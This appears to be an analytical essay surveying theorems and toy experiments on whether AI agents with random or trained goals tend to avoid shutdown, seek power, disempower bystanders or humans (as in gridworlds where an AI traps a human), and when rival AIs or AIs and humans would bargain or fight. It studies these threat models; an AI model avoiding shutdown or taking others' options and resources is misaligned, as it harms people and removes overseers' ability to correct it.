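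Most of the goals in the last row are bizarre. An agent with one of them might value pressing the second dead button and then the third above everything else. The paperclip maker doesn't care which buttons it pressed as long as there are paperclips. But many people care about their own conduct as well as its results, and would keep a promise even when breaking it would leave them with more options. The symmetry argument is weaker for such agents.

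### A more general random agent

Tarsney wanted a result that did not depend on rewards that add up over time. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes, and it can have any utility function over them. Three conditions express our ignorance of that function:

- Symmetry: if we swap the utilities of any outcomes, the new utility function is exactly as likely as the old one.
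- Regularity: every range of utility functions, however narrow, has some positive probability.
- Non-uniformity: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, because an agent like that would have no goals.

A random agent, in this sense, maximises the expected value of such a function and chooses at random between options that tie.

Each option gives the agent a set of lotteries that it could bring about through its later choices. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney defined "wider" in four ways. A form of power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option with more of it as the option with less, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the option with more, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses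 that option with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

| Form of power | The more powerful option offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift probability in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | Weak |
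| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, with room to shift probability in any direction | Strict |

Proposition 1 follows from inclusion. Extra lotteries can't make an agent worse off, and for some utility functions one of them is better than everything in the smaller set. Regularity gives those functions a positive probability. For all other utility functions, the two sets tie and the agent picks one at random, so overall it chooses the larger set more than half the time.

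With interiority (Proposition 2), the agent always gains from having the larger set, because it can take its favourite lottery from the smaller set and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Extra money or computing power might have this effect if it raised the agent's chances of success at anything it tried.

Permuted inclusion is weaker. Suppose an agent chooses between two machines that make paperclips, staples or pins. The first makes them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 respectively. The second has two settings, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second machine has more power by this definition, because its first setting matches the first machine with paperclips and staples swapped, and it also has another setting. But an agent that prefers paperclips to staples picks the first machine, and one that prefers staples picks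 the second. Both preferences are equally likely, so the extra setting doesn't make the agent more likely to pick the second machine (Proposition 3).

Under permuted interiority, an agent whose goal is unknown is strictly more likely to choose the more powerful option, but never certain to (Proposition 4). For example, suppose one machine yields staples with probability 0.8, and another yields paperclips with probability 0.8 but lets the agent adjust every probability by a few percentage points. The second machine gives the agent more power, but an agent that wants only staples will choose the first.

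Tarsney used these results to support some of the older claims about survival and information. Survival adds options because a dead agent gets a single lottery over outcomes, and a living agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Free information doesn't remove options, since an agent can always ignore it. He thought the case for resources was weaker because few resources help with every goal.

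The argument about survival can fail when there is a rival. A staple maker that would leave some steel alone if the paperclip maker died may destroy that steel if the paperclip maker lives, to keep its competitor from using it. The paperclip maker then can't get the same lottery by living and doing nothing as it would get by dying.

### Why there is no complete ranking

Most real options open some possibilities and close others, so inclusion and interiority will rarely rank them. The two permuted definitions can rank more pairs but still leave many unranked. Proposition 5 shows that no measure can give every situation a score such that random agents will tend to choose the higher-scoring one, and its proof uses only one choice between two branches.

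With three outcomes, the agent in the first branch chooses one to veto, and the other two then have probability 1/2 each. In the second branch, it chooses one outcome to boost to probability 3/5, which leaves the other two at 1/5 each.

| Agent | Utilities of the three outcomes | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easily pleased agent has only one bad outcome, so vetoing it guarantees a good one, while a boost would leave a 1/5 chance of the bad one. The hard-to-please agent has only one good outcome. A veto would give it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome, and the boost gives it a better chance.

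A distribution that satisfies all three conditions can still be concentrated almost entirely on easily pleased agents, in which case a random agent almost always takes the veto, or on hard-to-please agents, in which case it almost always takes the boost. A complete ranking would have to place one branch at least as high as the other, so its prediction would be wrong in one of these cases.

Tarsney considered a plausible score that takes the highest probability the agent can give to each event and averages it over all events. Three outcomes make eight events, including the impossible one and the certain one. The veto branch scores 5.5/8, or about 0.69, and the boost branch scores 5.2/8, or 0.65. The hard-to-please agent still chooses the boost, even though the veto scores higher.

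Knowing a little more about the agent's goal removes the difficulty. If the best outcome has utility 1, the worst 0 and the middle one *m*, the veto is worth (1 + *m*)/2 and the boost 3/5 + *m*/5, so the veto is better when *m* is above 1/3. If the three utilities are independent and equally likely to take any value, the middle one is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, and a random agent takes the veto two times in three. But this prediction depends on the assumed distribution, and not knowing the agent's goal gives no reason to choose that distribution over another.

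### Near-absolute power

The problem largely disappears when one option gives the agent absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option can be better, because every agent can then have its favourite outcome. Nearly absolute power is almost as good. Suppose a third branch lets the agent give any one outcome a probability of 0.95, leaving 0.025 for each of the others. Every agent would prefer this branch to the boost, and would prefer it to the veto unless it values its middle outcome at more than about 0.95.

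How much an agent would risk for absolute power still depends on its goal. Suppose an agent has no influence over which of three equally likely outcomes occurs. It can gamble on absolute power, but if the gamble fails, it gets its worst outcome. The hard-to-please agent has an expected utility of 1/3 if it does nothing, so it accepts any chance of failure below 2/3. The easily pleased agent has an expected utility of 2/3, so it accepts a chance of failure only below 1/3. If the easily pleased agent already has the veto, it won't accept any risk, because it is already sure of a good outcome.

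Tarsney pointed out that in a world like ours, even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power, and that pursuing power is risky and rules out some desirable things, such as a quiet private life.

He did not work out when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal, but he gave an example in which one agent's power does not reduce another's. Some friends are ordering a pizza, all so meek that they will go along with any toppings one of them suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a matter of rivalry when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, as with the paperclip and staple makers.

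If we know only that an agent in the test contest prefers more to less, the smallest share it will accept could be anything from a tiny amount to 80 units. An agent satisfied by having anything at all will take a tiny share over an even chance of 80 units, while one that has no use for less than 80 won't accept less. Two agents of the first kind can agree on almost any division of the 100 units, but two of the second kind can't agree on any. Both pairs may gather resources in much the same way before they meet, so watching them do it would not tell us whether they will fight.

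### More choices without more power

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also picked an agent's desires at random in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), but was more sceptical of the conclusions. In Gallow's model, every possible world has the same expected value to the agent, values above and below that average are equally likely, and the values of different worlds are independent. If the agent makes a single decision between two acts, it is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them brings in resources.

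With three or more acts, there is a small bias towards those that leave less to chance, at least if the values follow a normal distribution. An act with only one possible result may be very good or very bad, while an act with several averages them and usually falls near the middle. Suppose one act has only one possible result and two others each have two equally likely results. If the acts share no results, the first is best about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. Gallow saw no reason to think that gathering resources or improving oneself generally leaves less to chance, and thought that self-improvement might well leave more.

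Gallow found that agents making sequences of decisions are biased towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose a different prize is on offer each day for five days, and the game ends when the agent takes one. If the values of the prizes come from the same distribution, the agent takes the first only when it is the best of the five, so it waits four times in five. The same effect makes the agent go right three times in four in the graph with Off. Gallow also found a bias towards keeping one's desires in many simple cases. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will certainly make it choose the first prize. It then compares the better of two possible worlds with a third, and keeps its desires two times in three.

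Gallow doesn't dispute the counting, but denies that a bias towards having more choices amounts to a bias towards survival or power. The clearest example is Russian roulette. At each turn the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game and leaves it alive, or pull the trigger, which carries a one-in-six chance of death and, if it survives, gives it the same choice again. With three turns there are four plans, and three of them begin by pulling the trigger, so an agent equally likely to adopt any of the four will probably play.

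This is a good objection to the claim that random goals favour survival in every situation. It works because the model treats death as one more outcome, as likely to be good as any other. A paperclip maker that could keep producing for years would lose all that production by dying, so it would take the safe option unless winning gave it something better. Goals that reward continued activity make survival more valuable, but if we assume the agent has such a goal, its goal is no longer completely unknown.

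Gallow also doubted that an agent with a bias towards choices would want to remove other agents. They tend to force decisions on us, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. An agent can also be more likely to do one thing than another and still be unlikely to do either. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will say either number.

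Another objection was that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrifice, then of course it is useful, but so are birthday candles if getting them requires no sacrifice. Tarsney replied that his theorems are elementary but still informative. They imply that some agents will give something up or take a risk to get more options, and they bring survival and information under one principle. This seems right, though most of the choices that interest us involve tradeoffs, and his definitions often can't rank those.

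In an online discussion, a reader objected to Gallow that most random agents would gather intelligence, technology and resources early and use the extra control later. Gallow replied, "I am not at all confident about what would happen" in that decision. That seems reasonable, because the prediction depends heavily on the reader's assumption of an environment where early gains increase later control.

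### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering others

Thorstad accepts the theorems of Turner and colleagues, but argues that they are too weak to support fears of catastrophe. According to the theorems, optimal agents tend to keep their options open and avoid being shut down, but an agent can do both in pursuit of a benign goal, such as saving the whales.

The step from keeping options to taking resources from others is indeed missing. Turner and colleagues offered it only as a conjecture about very patient agents. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Thorstad's objection therefore applies mainly to people who cite the theorems as proof of more than this. It is also weaker for our two rivals, since any steel the paperclip maker keeps available for its own use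 is steel the staple maker can't have. Even then, we can't work out from the theorems how much steel the paperclip maker would keep, or whether it would fight for it.

Thorstad next considers how easily designers could remove the danger. Suppose they replace the single Off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it only counts sheep. In the small graph, ten such states would make Dreamland the best destination for 10 out of every 13 strict rankings, so most agents should go there. If that reasoning holds, the threat has an easy fix. One could object that a clever agent would see that all the dream states are much alike, but then counting states is a poor guide to what agents want, which also weakens the argument about Off.

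The best reply is to count only differences that could plausibly matter to the agent's goal. To a paperclip maker, every dream state is the same, because none contains paperclips, so Dreamland counts once, and A, B and C outnumber it as they outnumbered Off. This preserves the conclusion, but we now need to know which differences matter to likely goals. If A, B and C also looked alike to the agent, for example, Off would be its favourite half the time. The theorem was attractive because it seemed to work without such knowledge.

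Thorstad's last objection is that permuting an agent's goals tells us little about the agent. Suppose an agent values the end state Off at 3 and the other end states at 2, 1 and 0. Most ways of shuffling those numbers would make the agent avoid shutdown, but that doesn't mean it came close to having one of those other goals. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and doesn't think a slightly different upbringing would have swapped those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make Thorstad more likely to commit a crime.

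I think this is the most serious objection, because training does not shuffle rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but said it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad is more optimistic about systems that learn from a great deal of human writing. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understood the reasons, but weaker evidence of how a more capable system would act when it had something to gain.

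Tarsney thinks a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't argue that real systems will have random goals, and says their goals may predictably make them uninterested in power or well enough aligned with human values to use it harmlessly. He also doesn't calculate how often a random agent would seek power when it is likely to fail and failure would leave it much worse off, as when an agent is deciding whether to fight an equal.

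## Two agents with unrelated goals in one small world

The theorems about random goals concern a single agent, so we can't use them to predict whether a paperclip maker and a staple maker would want to be in the same places. In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo of Gladstone AI reported relevant experiments in which they put two agents on a small grid and calculated how much every pair of positions was worth to each agent.

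### The set-up

One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. At each step, both choose at the same time whether to stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. A state is the pair of their positions, so a 3 by 3 grid has 9 × 9 = 81 states.

Harris and Suo assumed that the AI learns much faster than the human, just as humans learn much faster than evolution changes their surroundings. To the AI, the human therefore appears to stand still. The procedure has five steps:

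1. Draw a random goal for each agent, by giving every state a reward between 0 and 1 for the human and another for the AI.
2. Find the human's best policy while the AI moves at random, as if the AI were part of the landscape.
3. Freeze the human's policy and find the AI's best policy against it.
4. Work out how much reward each agent then gets from every starting state.
5. Repeat with new goals and average the results.

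The averages give a two-agent version of POWER. The formula is the single-agent one, except that it now averages over both agents' goals. The AI's *V* is still the most it can get from a state, but the human's *V* is what its frozen policy earns when the AI plays its best policy. The human learned that policy in a world without a competent AI, so its POWER measures how well the policy works after the AI arrives.

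If both agents optimised at once, we would look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither agent could improve on alone. A game can have several of these, and then POWER has no single value. Having the agents learn in a fixed order avoids this problem. In 2021 Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, got around it by taking any set of strategies as given and measuring how well each player could do by changing only its own. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, the players' POWERs add up to at least the total reward available, and to exactly that total only at a Nash equilibrium. For example, two beginners at chess could each win by playing perfectly against the other's mistakes. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, their POWERs add up to 2, although their scores always add up to 0, and this surplus disappears as both learn to stop making mistakes.

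Two agents can be aligned in their final goals or in their instrumental goals. Their final goals are aligned if they like the same outcomes, which Harris and Suo measured by the correlation between the agents' rewards. Their instrumental goals are aligned if the same situations are useful to both, which Harris and Suo measured by the correlation between the agents' POWERs across all states. Agents with identical rewards also have identical POWERs, but in the experiments, agents with unrelated rewards did not have unrelated POWERs.

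### Results on the 3 by 3 grid

A single agent on this grid has the most POWER in the centre, where it has the most moves available and no cell is more than two steps away. With two agents, the human's POWER also depends on where the AI is.

When the agents had identical goals, the human benefited from the AI's freedom of movement. The human's POWER was 0.921 with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner, slightly higher than the 0.914 when they swapped places. The AI was the better player, so the human gained more from the AI's options than from its own.

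When the goals were independent, the human's POWER was highest when the human was in the centre and the AI was in a corner, and it fell as the AI gained options. The AI's POWER depended on its own position and hardly on the human's. The correlation between their POWERs was about −0.5. Harris and Suo called this "instrumental misalignment by default".

### The same effect by hand

A much smaller case shows where the negative correlation comes from. Suppose each agent has one or two moves and cares only about the next step, so its POWER is the reward it expects at that step. Each combination of moves leads to a different state. For each state, one coin flip decides whether it is worth 0 or 1 to the human, and a separate flip decides whether it is worth 0 or 1 to the AI.

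If the human has two moves and the AI has one, the human picks the better of two coin flips, each worth 0 or 1. The human gets 1 unless both flips are 0, so their POWER is 3/4.

If the AI also has two moves, there are four possible states. The human expects the AI to move at random, so it chooses the move with the higher average reward. That average is 1 with probability 7/16, 1/2 with probability 8/16 and 0 with probability 1/16, so the human expects 11/16. The AI's choice doesn't depend on the human's rewards, so the human does get 11/16 on average. The AI knows the human's move and picks the better of its own two remaining coin-flip rewards, which gives it an average of 3/4 instead of 1/2.

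| Human's moves | AI's moves | Human's POWER, unrelated goals | AI's POWER, unrelated goals | Each agent's POWER, identical goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The correlation between the two POWERs over these four cases is −0.14 when the goals are unrelated. The AI's second move makes the result of the human's choice less certain, so choosing well is worth less to the human. With identical goals, the same move helps the human because the AI uses it to reach a state they both like. The two agents then fail only if all four states are worth 0, which happens one time in sixteen.

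### How much alignment is enough

The experimenters mixed the two cases to find out how similar the goals must be before the competition stops. With probability *p* they gave both agents the same rewards, and otherwise they drew each agent's rewards independently, so the correlation between the rewards was *p*. On the 3 by 3 grid, the correlation between the agents' POWERs stayed negative until *p* reached about 0.2.

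We can do the same by hand. If the human has two moves, giving the AI a second one changes the human's POWER from 3/4 to

(1 − *p*) × 11/16 + *p* × 15/16 = 11/16 + *p*/4,

which is an improvement only if *p* is above 1/4. But the correlation across all four cases becomes positive at a *p* of about 0.07. Between those values, the agents' instrumental goals are aligned on the whole, yet a human with two moves would still prefer the AI to have only one. A positive correlation therefore doesn't rule out particular conflicts. Two friends building together in the video game Minecraft may want mostly the same situations, but only one of them can mine a given block of gold.

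The correlation between final goals can also be misleading. Suppose the human ranks 100 outcomes from 1 to 100, and the AI's ranking is the same except that the human's best and worst outcomes are swapped. The correlation is 0.88, but an AI that could choose any outcome would choose the human's worst. The experimenters recognised this problem and did not think the correlation would be a useful measure of alignment in practice.

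### Why unrelated goals clash

The agents on the 3 by 3 grid could pass through each other and occupy the same cell, so neither could block the other. They interacted only because each state was a pair of positions with its own random reward. Harris and Suo explained in a footnote that when the AI moves to another cell, the human faces a completely different set of rewards.

If each agent's reward instead depended only on its own position, a human with two moves in the hand-worked example would have a POWER of 3/4 whatever the AI did, and the correlation would be exactly 0. The correlation would also be 0 on the 3 by 3 grid, since each agent would in effect have the grid to itself. So the figure of −0.5 applies to agents whose goals are partly about where the other one is. A paperclip maker cares whether the staple maker has used up the steel, not where it stands, and the two can compete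 over steel only in a world where one agent's actions change what is available to the other.

Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, found a similar dependence in trained agents that allocate resources. Giving the agents more similar targets reduced the coordination gap, a measure based on lost reward, when they acted on a shared state. When each agent had its own copy of the state, more similar targets made no difference for agents that learned independently.

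### A maze in which agents can block each other

The next experiments used a 31-cell maze and gave the agents independent goals. Even for an agent alone in the maze, POWER depended heavily on the planning horizon, which was set by the discount rate γ. At γ = 0.01, the agent had roughly equal POWER at every junction, because it cared only about the moves immediately available. At γ = 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle. The far corner was at least 10 steps from one outlying junction, while every cell was within 7 steps of a central junction. The same pattern of POWER appeared on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

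We might therefore expect far-sighted agents to compete more, since they value the same few places. But while the agents could still share cells, the far-sighted pair had the weaker negative correlation. Harris and Suo then forbade the agents to occupy the same cell, which reduced the number of states from 961 to 930:

| Planning horizon | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
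| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The new rule brought the short-sighted agents' interests closer together, because neither wants to be next to something that blocks its way. In one pair of states, the human is in the same cell in both, while the AI is either beside it in a corridor or further away at a junction. When the agents could share a cell, the human was better off with the AI in the corridor, where the AI had fewer options (0.680 against 0.653). Under the new rule, the human was better off with the AI at the junction (0.651 against 0.640).

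When the agents were far-sighted, the rule made things worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, and the AI's POWER was highest when the human was inside it and the AI was close enough to block the way out, while the human's POWER in those states was low. This pattern appeared abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. At lower values, the AI got no visible benefit from being able to trap the human.

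The two figures of −0.45 therefore describe quite different situations, so we can't judge how severe a conflict is from the correlation alone. The AI probably gains from trapping the human partly because of the artificial goals, since an AI that cares where the human is benefits from controlling where the human can go. But the human's loss doesn't depend on those goals, because a human shut in a corridor can't reach the rest of the maze.

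### What the experiments leave out

These are toy worlds, and Harris and Suo described their results as anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. They reported only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They thought instrumental misalignment by default was fairly robust, but said they could be wrong and that being wrong would be good news.

Several choices in the set-up could change the results. Each state's reward was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, whereas real rewards are often rare and very unequal. In early tests, the human was generally easier to exploit later if the AI had followed a fixed pattern, instead of moving at random, while the human was learning.

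The order of learning is a bigger problem for us. The AI plays perfectly and knows the human's policy, while the human never learns that the AI exists. This may be a reasonable model of a person facing a vastly faster mind, but it's a poor model of two evenly matched factories. Neither agent can retaliate or make an offer, so we can't infer from the results whether two agents that want the same position would fight over it or settle.

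The goals are also chosen at random, which Thorstad considered the wrong way to predict what goals a trained system will have. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, partly answered this objection for single agents. They considered only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and argued that, under some assumptions, an agent with such a goal is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is mathematical, with no experiment, and also assumes that training leaves the agent with some goal of this kind.

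Gladstone AI released the gridworld code as POWERplay so others could vary these assumptions. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, cites it as the work that made power-seeking incentives measurable in small worlds, including those with several agents.

### Trained agents

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later experiment, in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They trained an assistant to help one simulated person, the user, on a 5 by 5 grid containing boxes and a second person, the bystander. The assistant's reward had no term for the bystander. They then measured the bystander's empowerment, meaning how much its actions influenced where things would be three steps later, and compared it with the bystander's empowerment when the assistant acted at random.

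They used two training objectives and four levels of ability, with 100 random layouts for each level. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
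| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Under the paper's definition, any loss counts as harm, however small. An assistant that helped and harmed the bystander equally often would score about 50%, so most of the figures in the first two rows are weak evidence of a general tendency to harm. The 96% figure is much stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant serving the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment already assumed in its calculations that the bystander moved randomly, so it had less reason to freeze it.

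Like the gridworlds, these results show that an agent can take away another's options without having any goal against it. The assistant serves the user's goal and places no value of its own on where the bystander stands, which avoids the oddest feature of the earlier goals. In one layout the bystander started trapped behind a box, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed to go to that corner. But greater ability didn't always lead to more harm. Under one objective, assistants that could move any box harmed the bystander less often than those that had to stand next to a box to move it, perhaps because they had more ways to help the user.

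Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The new objective also reduced the user's reward.

The comparison with POWER is loose, because empowerment measures influence regardless of whether it is useful. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an assistant maximising a person's empowerment may offer them wide control over irrelevant details rather than a tool that achieves any goal they might have.

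A rough counterpart to the threshold of 0.2 comes from *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, in which Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained selfish agents in small video games and then made them share more and more of their rewards until they cooperated fully. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if some are left in the patch. They cooperated fully only when each agent kept no more than about 29% of its own reward and divided the rest among the other six, so that a neighbour's apple was worth about 40% as much to it as its own. In Clean Up, where someone has to clean a river before apples will grow, each agent could keep no more than about 25%.

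If the agents' original rewards were independent and equally variable, that much sharing would produce a correlation of about 0.8 between any two agents' rewards in Commons Harvest and 0.9 in Clean Up. These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.2, because full cooperation is a much higher standard than no longer wanting opposite situations, and because all the agents wanted the same apples. A third game, Externality Mushrooms, needed no sharing. The mushrooms that benefited everyone grew back when eaten, so even a selfish agent did best by eating them.

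The number of agents also mattered. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents kept the apples growing in all five training runs without sharing any reward, and only groups of five to seven picked the patches bare. With fewer agents, each one bears a larger share of the loss from overpicking.

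## Two maximisers who must divide the same stock or fight over it

Two evenly matched factories can make threats and offers, which the human and the AI in Harris and Suo's gridworlds could not. In the test contest, the paperclip maker and the staple maker would each like all 100 units, but this alone doesn't give either of them a good reason to fight.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI's willingness to attack depends on how the utility it expects from cooperating compares with what it would get from a successful attack and from a failed one. Call these *C*, *S* and *F*, and let *q* be the chance that an attack succeeds. The agent does better to attack only if

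*q* × *S* + (1 − *q*) × *F* > *C*,

which means that *q* has to be more than (*C* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*).

If the staple maker offers half the stock, *C* is 50, *S* is 80 and *F* is 0, so the paperclip maker should fight only if its chance of winning, *q*, is above 62.5%. The drives Omohundro described look most alarming in an agent so powerful that *q* is close to 1, because such an agent gains by attacking whenever victory is worth more than cooperation. Shulman argued that an agent that might lose is less dangerous because its attack is less likely to work and it has less motive to try.

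In case we can't make AIs reliably safe, Shulman suggested that we build AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, so that cooperating gets them nearly everything they could win. He also suggested that we commit ourselves, in a way the AIs would believe, to terms that leave them little to gain from aggression.

### Two agents that value every unit equally

Suppose that each agent's utility rises linearly with the number of units it holds. A fight is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40 units to each of them, so each will accept 40 or more. Any division that gives the paperclip maker between 40 and 60 units is at least as good for both as fighting, and any division strictly inside those limits is better for both. The range is 20 units wide because avoiding a fight saves 20 units for the agents to share.

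The political scientist James Fearon made this argument about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his example, two states can divide $100 or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War has an expected value of $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. This range is wider than the one in the test contest because war would cost the two sides $40 in total. More generally, if the prize is worth 1, state A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ, then both prefer a split to war when A's share is between *p* − *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ.

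The philosopher Simon Goldstein applied the model to a possible war between AIs and humanity. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses the same figures as the test contest, a 50% chance of victory and 20% of the resources destroyed, and values war at 0.4 of the total. (The formula in the text for the top of the range, (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), where *d* is the proportion destroyed, is actually the other side's minimum. The top of the range is 1 minus that, or 0.6.)

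Two agents can both prefer a deal to a fight even when one of them expects to gain from fighting. Suppose the paperclip maker now holds 25 units and the staple maker holds 75. The paperclip maker would rather fight, which is worth 40 units to it, than keep its 25. But a fight is worth only 40 to the staple maker too, so it would rather hand over 15 units, or even 34, than risk all 75. Fearon complained that many accounts of war explained why a state might prefer war to the status quo, but not why the two states failed to find a deal that both preferred to war.

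### What moves the range

If the paperclip maker would win a fight with probability *p* and the fight would destroy *c* of the 100 units, the paperclip maker needs at least *p*(100 − *c*) units to accept a division, and the staple maker needs at least (1 − *p*)(100 − *c*). These minimums add up to 100 − *c*, so there are always *c* units left to bargain over.

| Paperclip maker's chance of winning | Units a fight destroys | Paperclip maker needs | Staple maker needs | Paperclip maker's share in a deal |
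|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 24 | 56 | 24 to 44 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 72 | 8 | 72 to 92 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49 | 49 | 49 to 51 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 to 80 |

In this model, changing the odds shifts the range without narrowing it, so a lopsided contest is no harder to settle than an even one. Reducing the losses from war does narrow the range. If war caused no losses, two equals could settle only on a 50–50 division, and they would be indifferent between accepting it and fighting.

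A peaceful deal can still be terrible for one of the agents. When the paperclip maker has a 0.9 chance of winning, the staple maker ends up with between 8 and 28 units. If the paperclip maker can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer 8 or slightly more. The mathematician John Nash devised a common rule for predicting bargains, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with fighting. Here it gives the staple maker 18.

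Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses this fact to argue against the hope that humans and advanced AIs will stay on good terms because they need each other. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which can be less than it had before the two sides met. If the staple maker had 50 units to itself before this much stronger rival arrived, it will lose at least 22 of them in any deal the rival accepts. The weaker side can also lose out without violence, since, as Mohseni notes, an AI could outbid people for land, energy and materials.

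If the stronger side is sure to win and needs nothing from the weaker one, the weaker side can keep at most as much as its opponent would lose by fighting. Mohseni measures that loss as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. Suppose the AI is the stronger side and humans could destroy 20 of the 100 units it could produce. If the AI becomes ten times as productive and humans can still destroy only 20 units, the fraction falls from 20% to 2%, and so does the largest share humans could hold out for. Mohseni assumes without proof that the damage humans can do will grow more slowly than what AIs can produce. This seems plausible for an AI spread over many sites, but less so for one that relies on a few large factories or data centres, where sabotage would destroy more as output grew.

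### An agent that wants to be ahead

All of this changes if the agents care about their lead. Suppose the paperclip maker's utility is the number of units it holds minus the number the staple maker holds. A share of *s* is then worth *s* − (100 − *s*) = 2*s* − 100. After a fight, it is 80 units ahead half the time and 80 behind the other half, so fighting is worth 0, and it needs

2*s* − 100 = 0, or *s* = 50.

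If the staple maker also wants to be ahead, it needs 50 as well. The agents can still divide the stock equally, but neither gains from this, and either would fight rather than accept 49.

Giving one side an advantage doesn't create a deal that both agents prefer to fighting. If the paperclip maker has a 0.6 chance of winning, a fight is worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 80 = 16 to it, so it needs 58 units to do as well from a deal. The same fight is worth −16 to the staple maker, which needs 42. The demands add up to exactly 100 whatever the odds, because one agent's lead is the other's deficit.

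The table shows what happens to each side's demand as war becomes more destructive, with the paperclip maker's chance of winning still at 0.6:

| Units a fight destroys | Demands if both want the most units | Demands if both want the biggest lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| 20 | 48 and 32 | 58 and 42 |
| 60 | 24 and 16 | 54 and 46 |
| 100 | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |

When both agents want the most units, each lowers its demand as the damage from fighting rises, which is how deterrence is supposed to work. When each wants the biggest lead over the other, only the stronger agent lowers its demand, and the weaker one raises its own by the same amount. This happens because destruction shrinks both the winner's lead and the loser's deficit. These effects cancel out for both agents at even odds, but at uneven odds the agent more likely to lose prefers more destruction. A war that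 destroyed everything would leave the agents tied, so both would value it exactly as much as an equal division.

Some agents might want the largest share of whatever survives, instead of the largest lead. The damage from fighting doesn't matter to them, because the winner holds 100% of the remaining units whether 80 or 8 are left. If one agent has a 0.6 chance of winning, it demands 60 units and its rival demands 40, however much the fight would destroy, unless it would destroy everything.

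An agent might also care about its rival's holdings only a little. Suppose each agent's utility is its own units minus *k* times its rival's, so that *k* is 0 for an ordinary maximiser and 1 for an agent that wants only to be ahead. At even odds, its least acceptable share solves

*s* − *k*(100 − *s*) = 40 − 40*k*,

which gives *s* = (40 + 60*k*)/(1 + *k*). If both agents have the same *k*, the width of the bargaining range is 100 minus twice that, or

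20 × (1 − *k*)/(1 + *k*).

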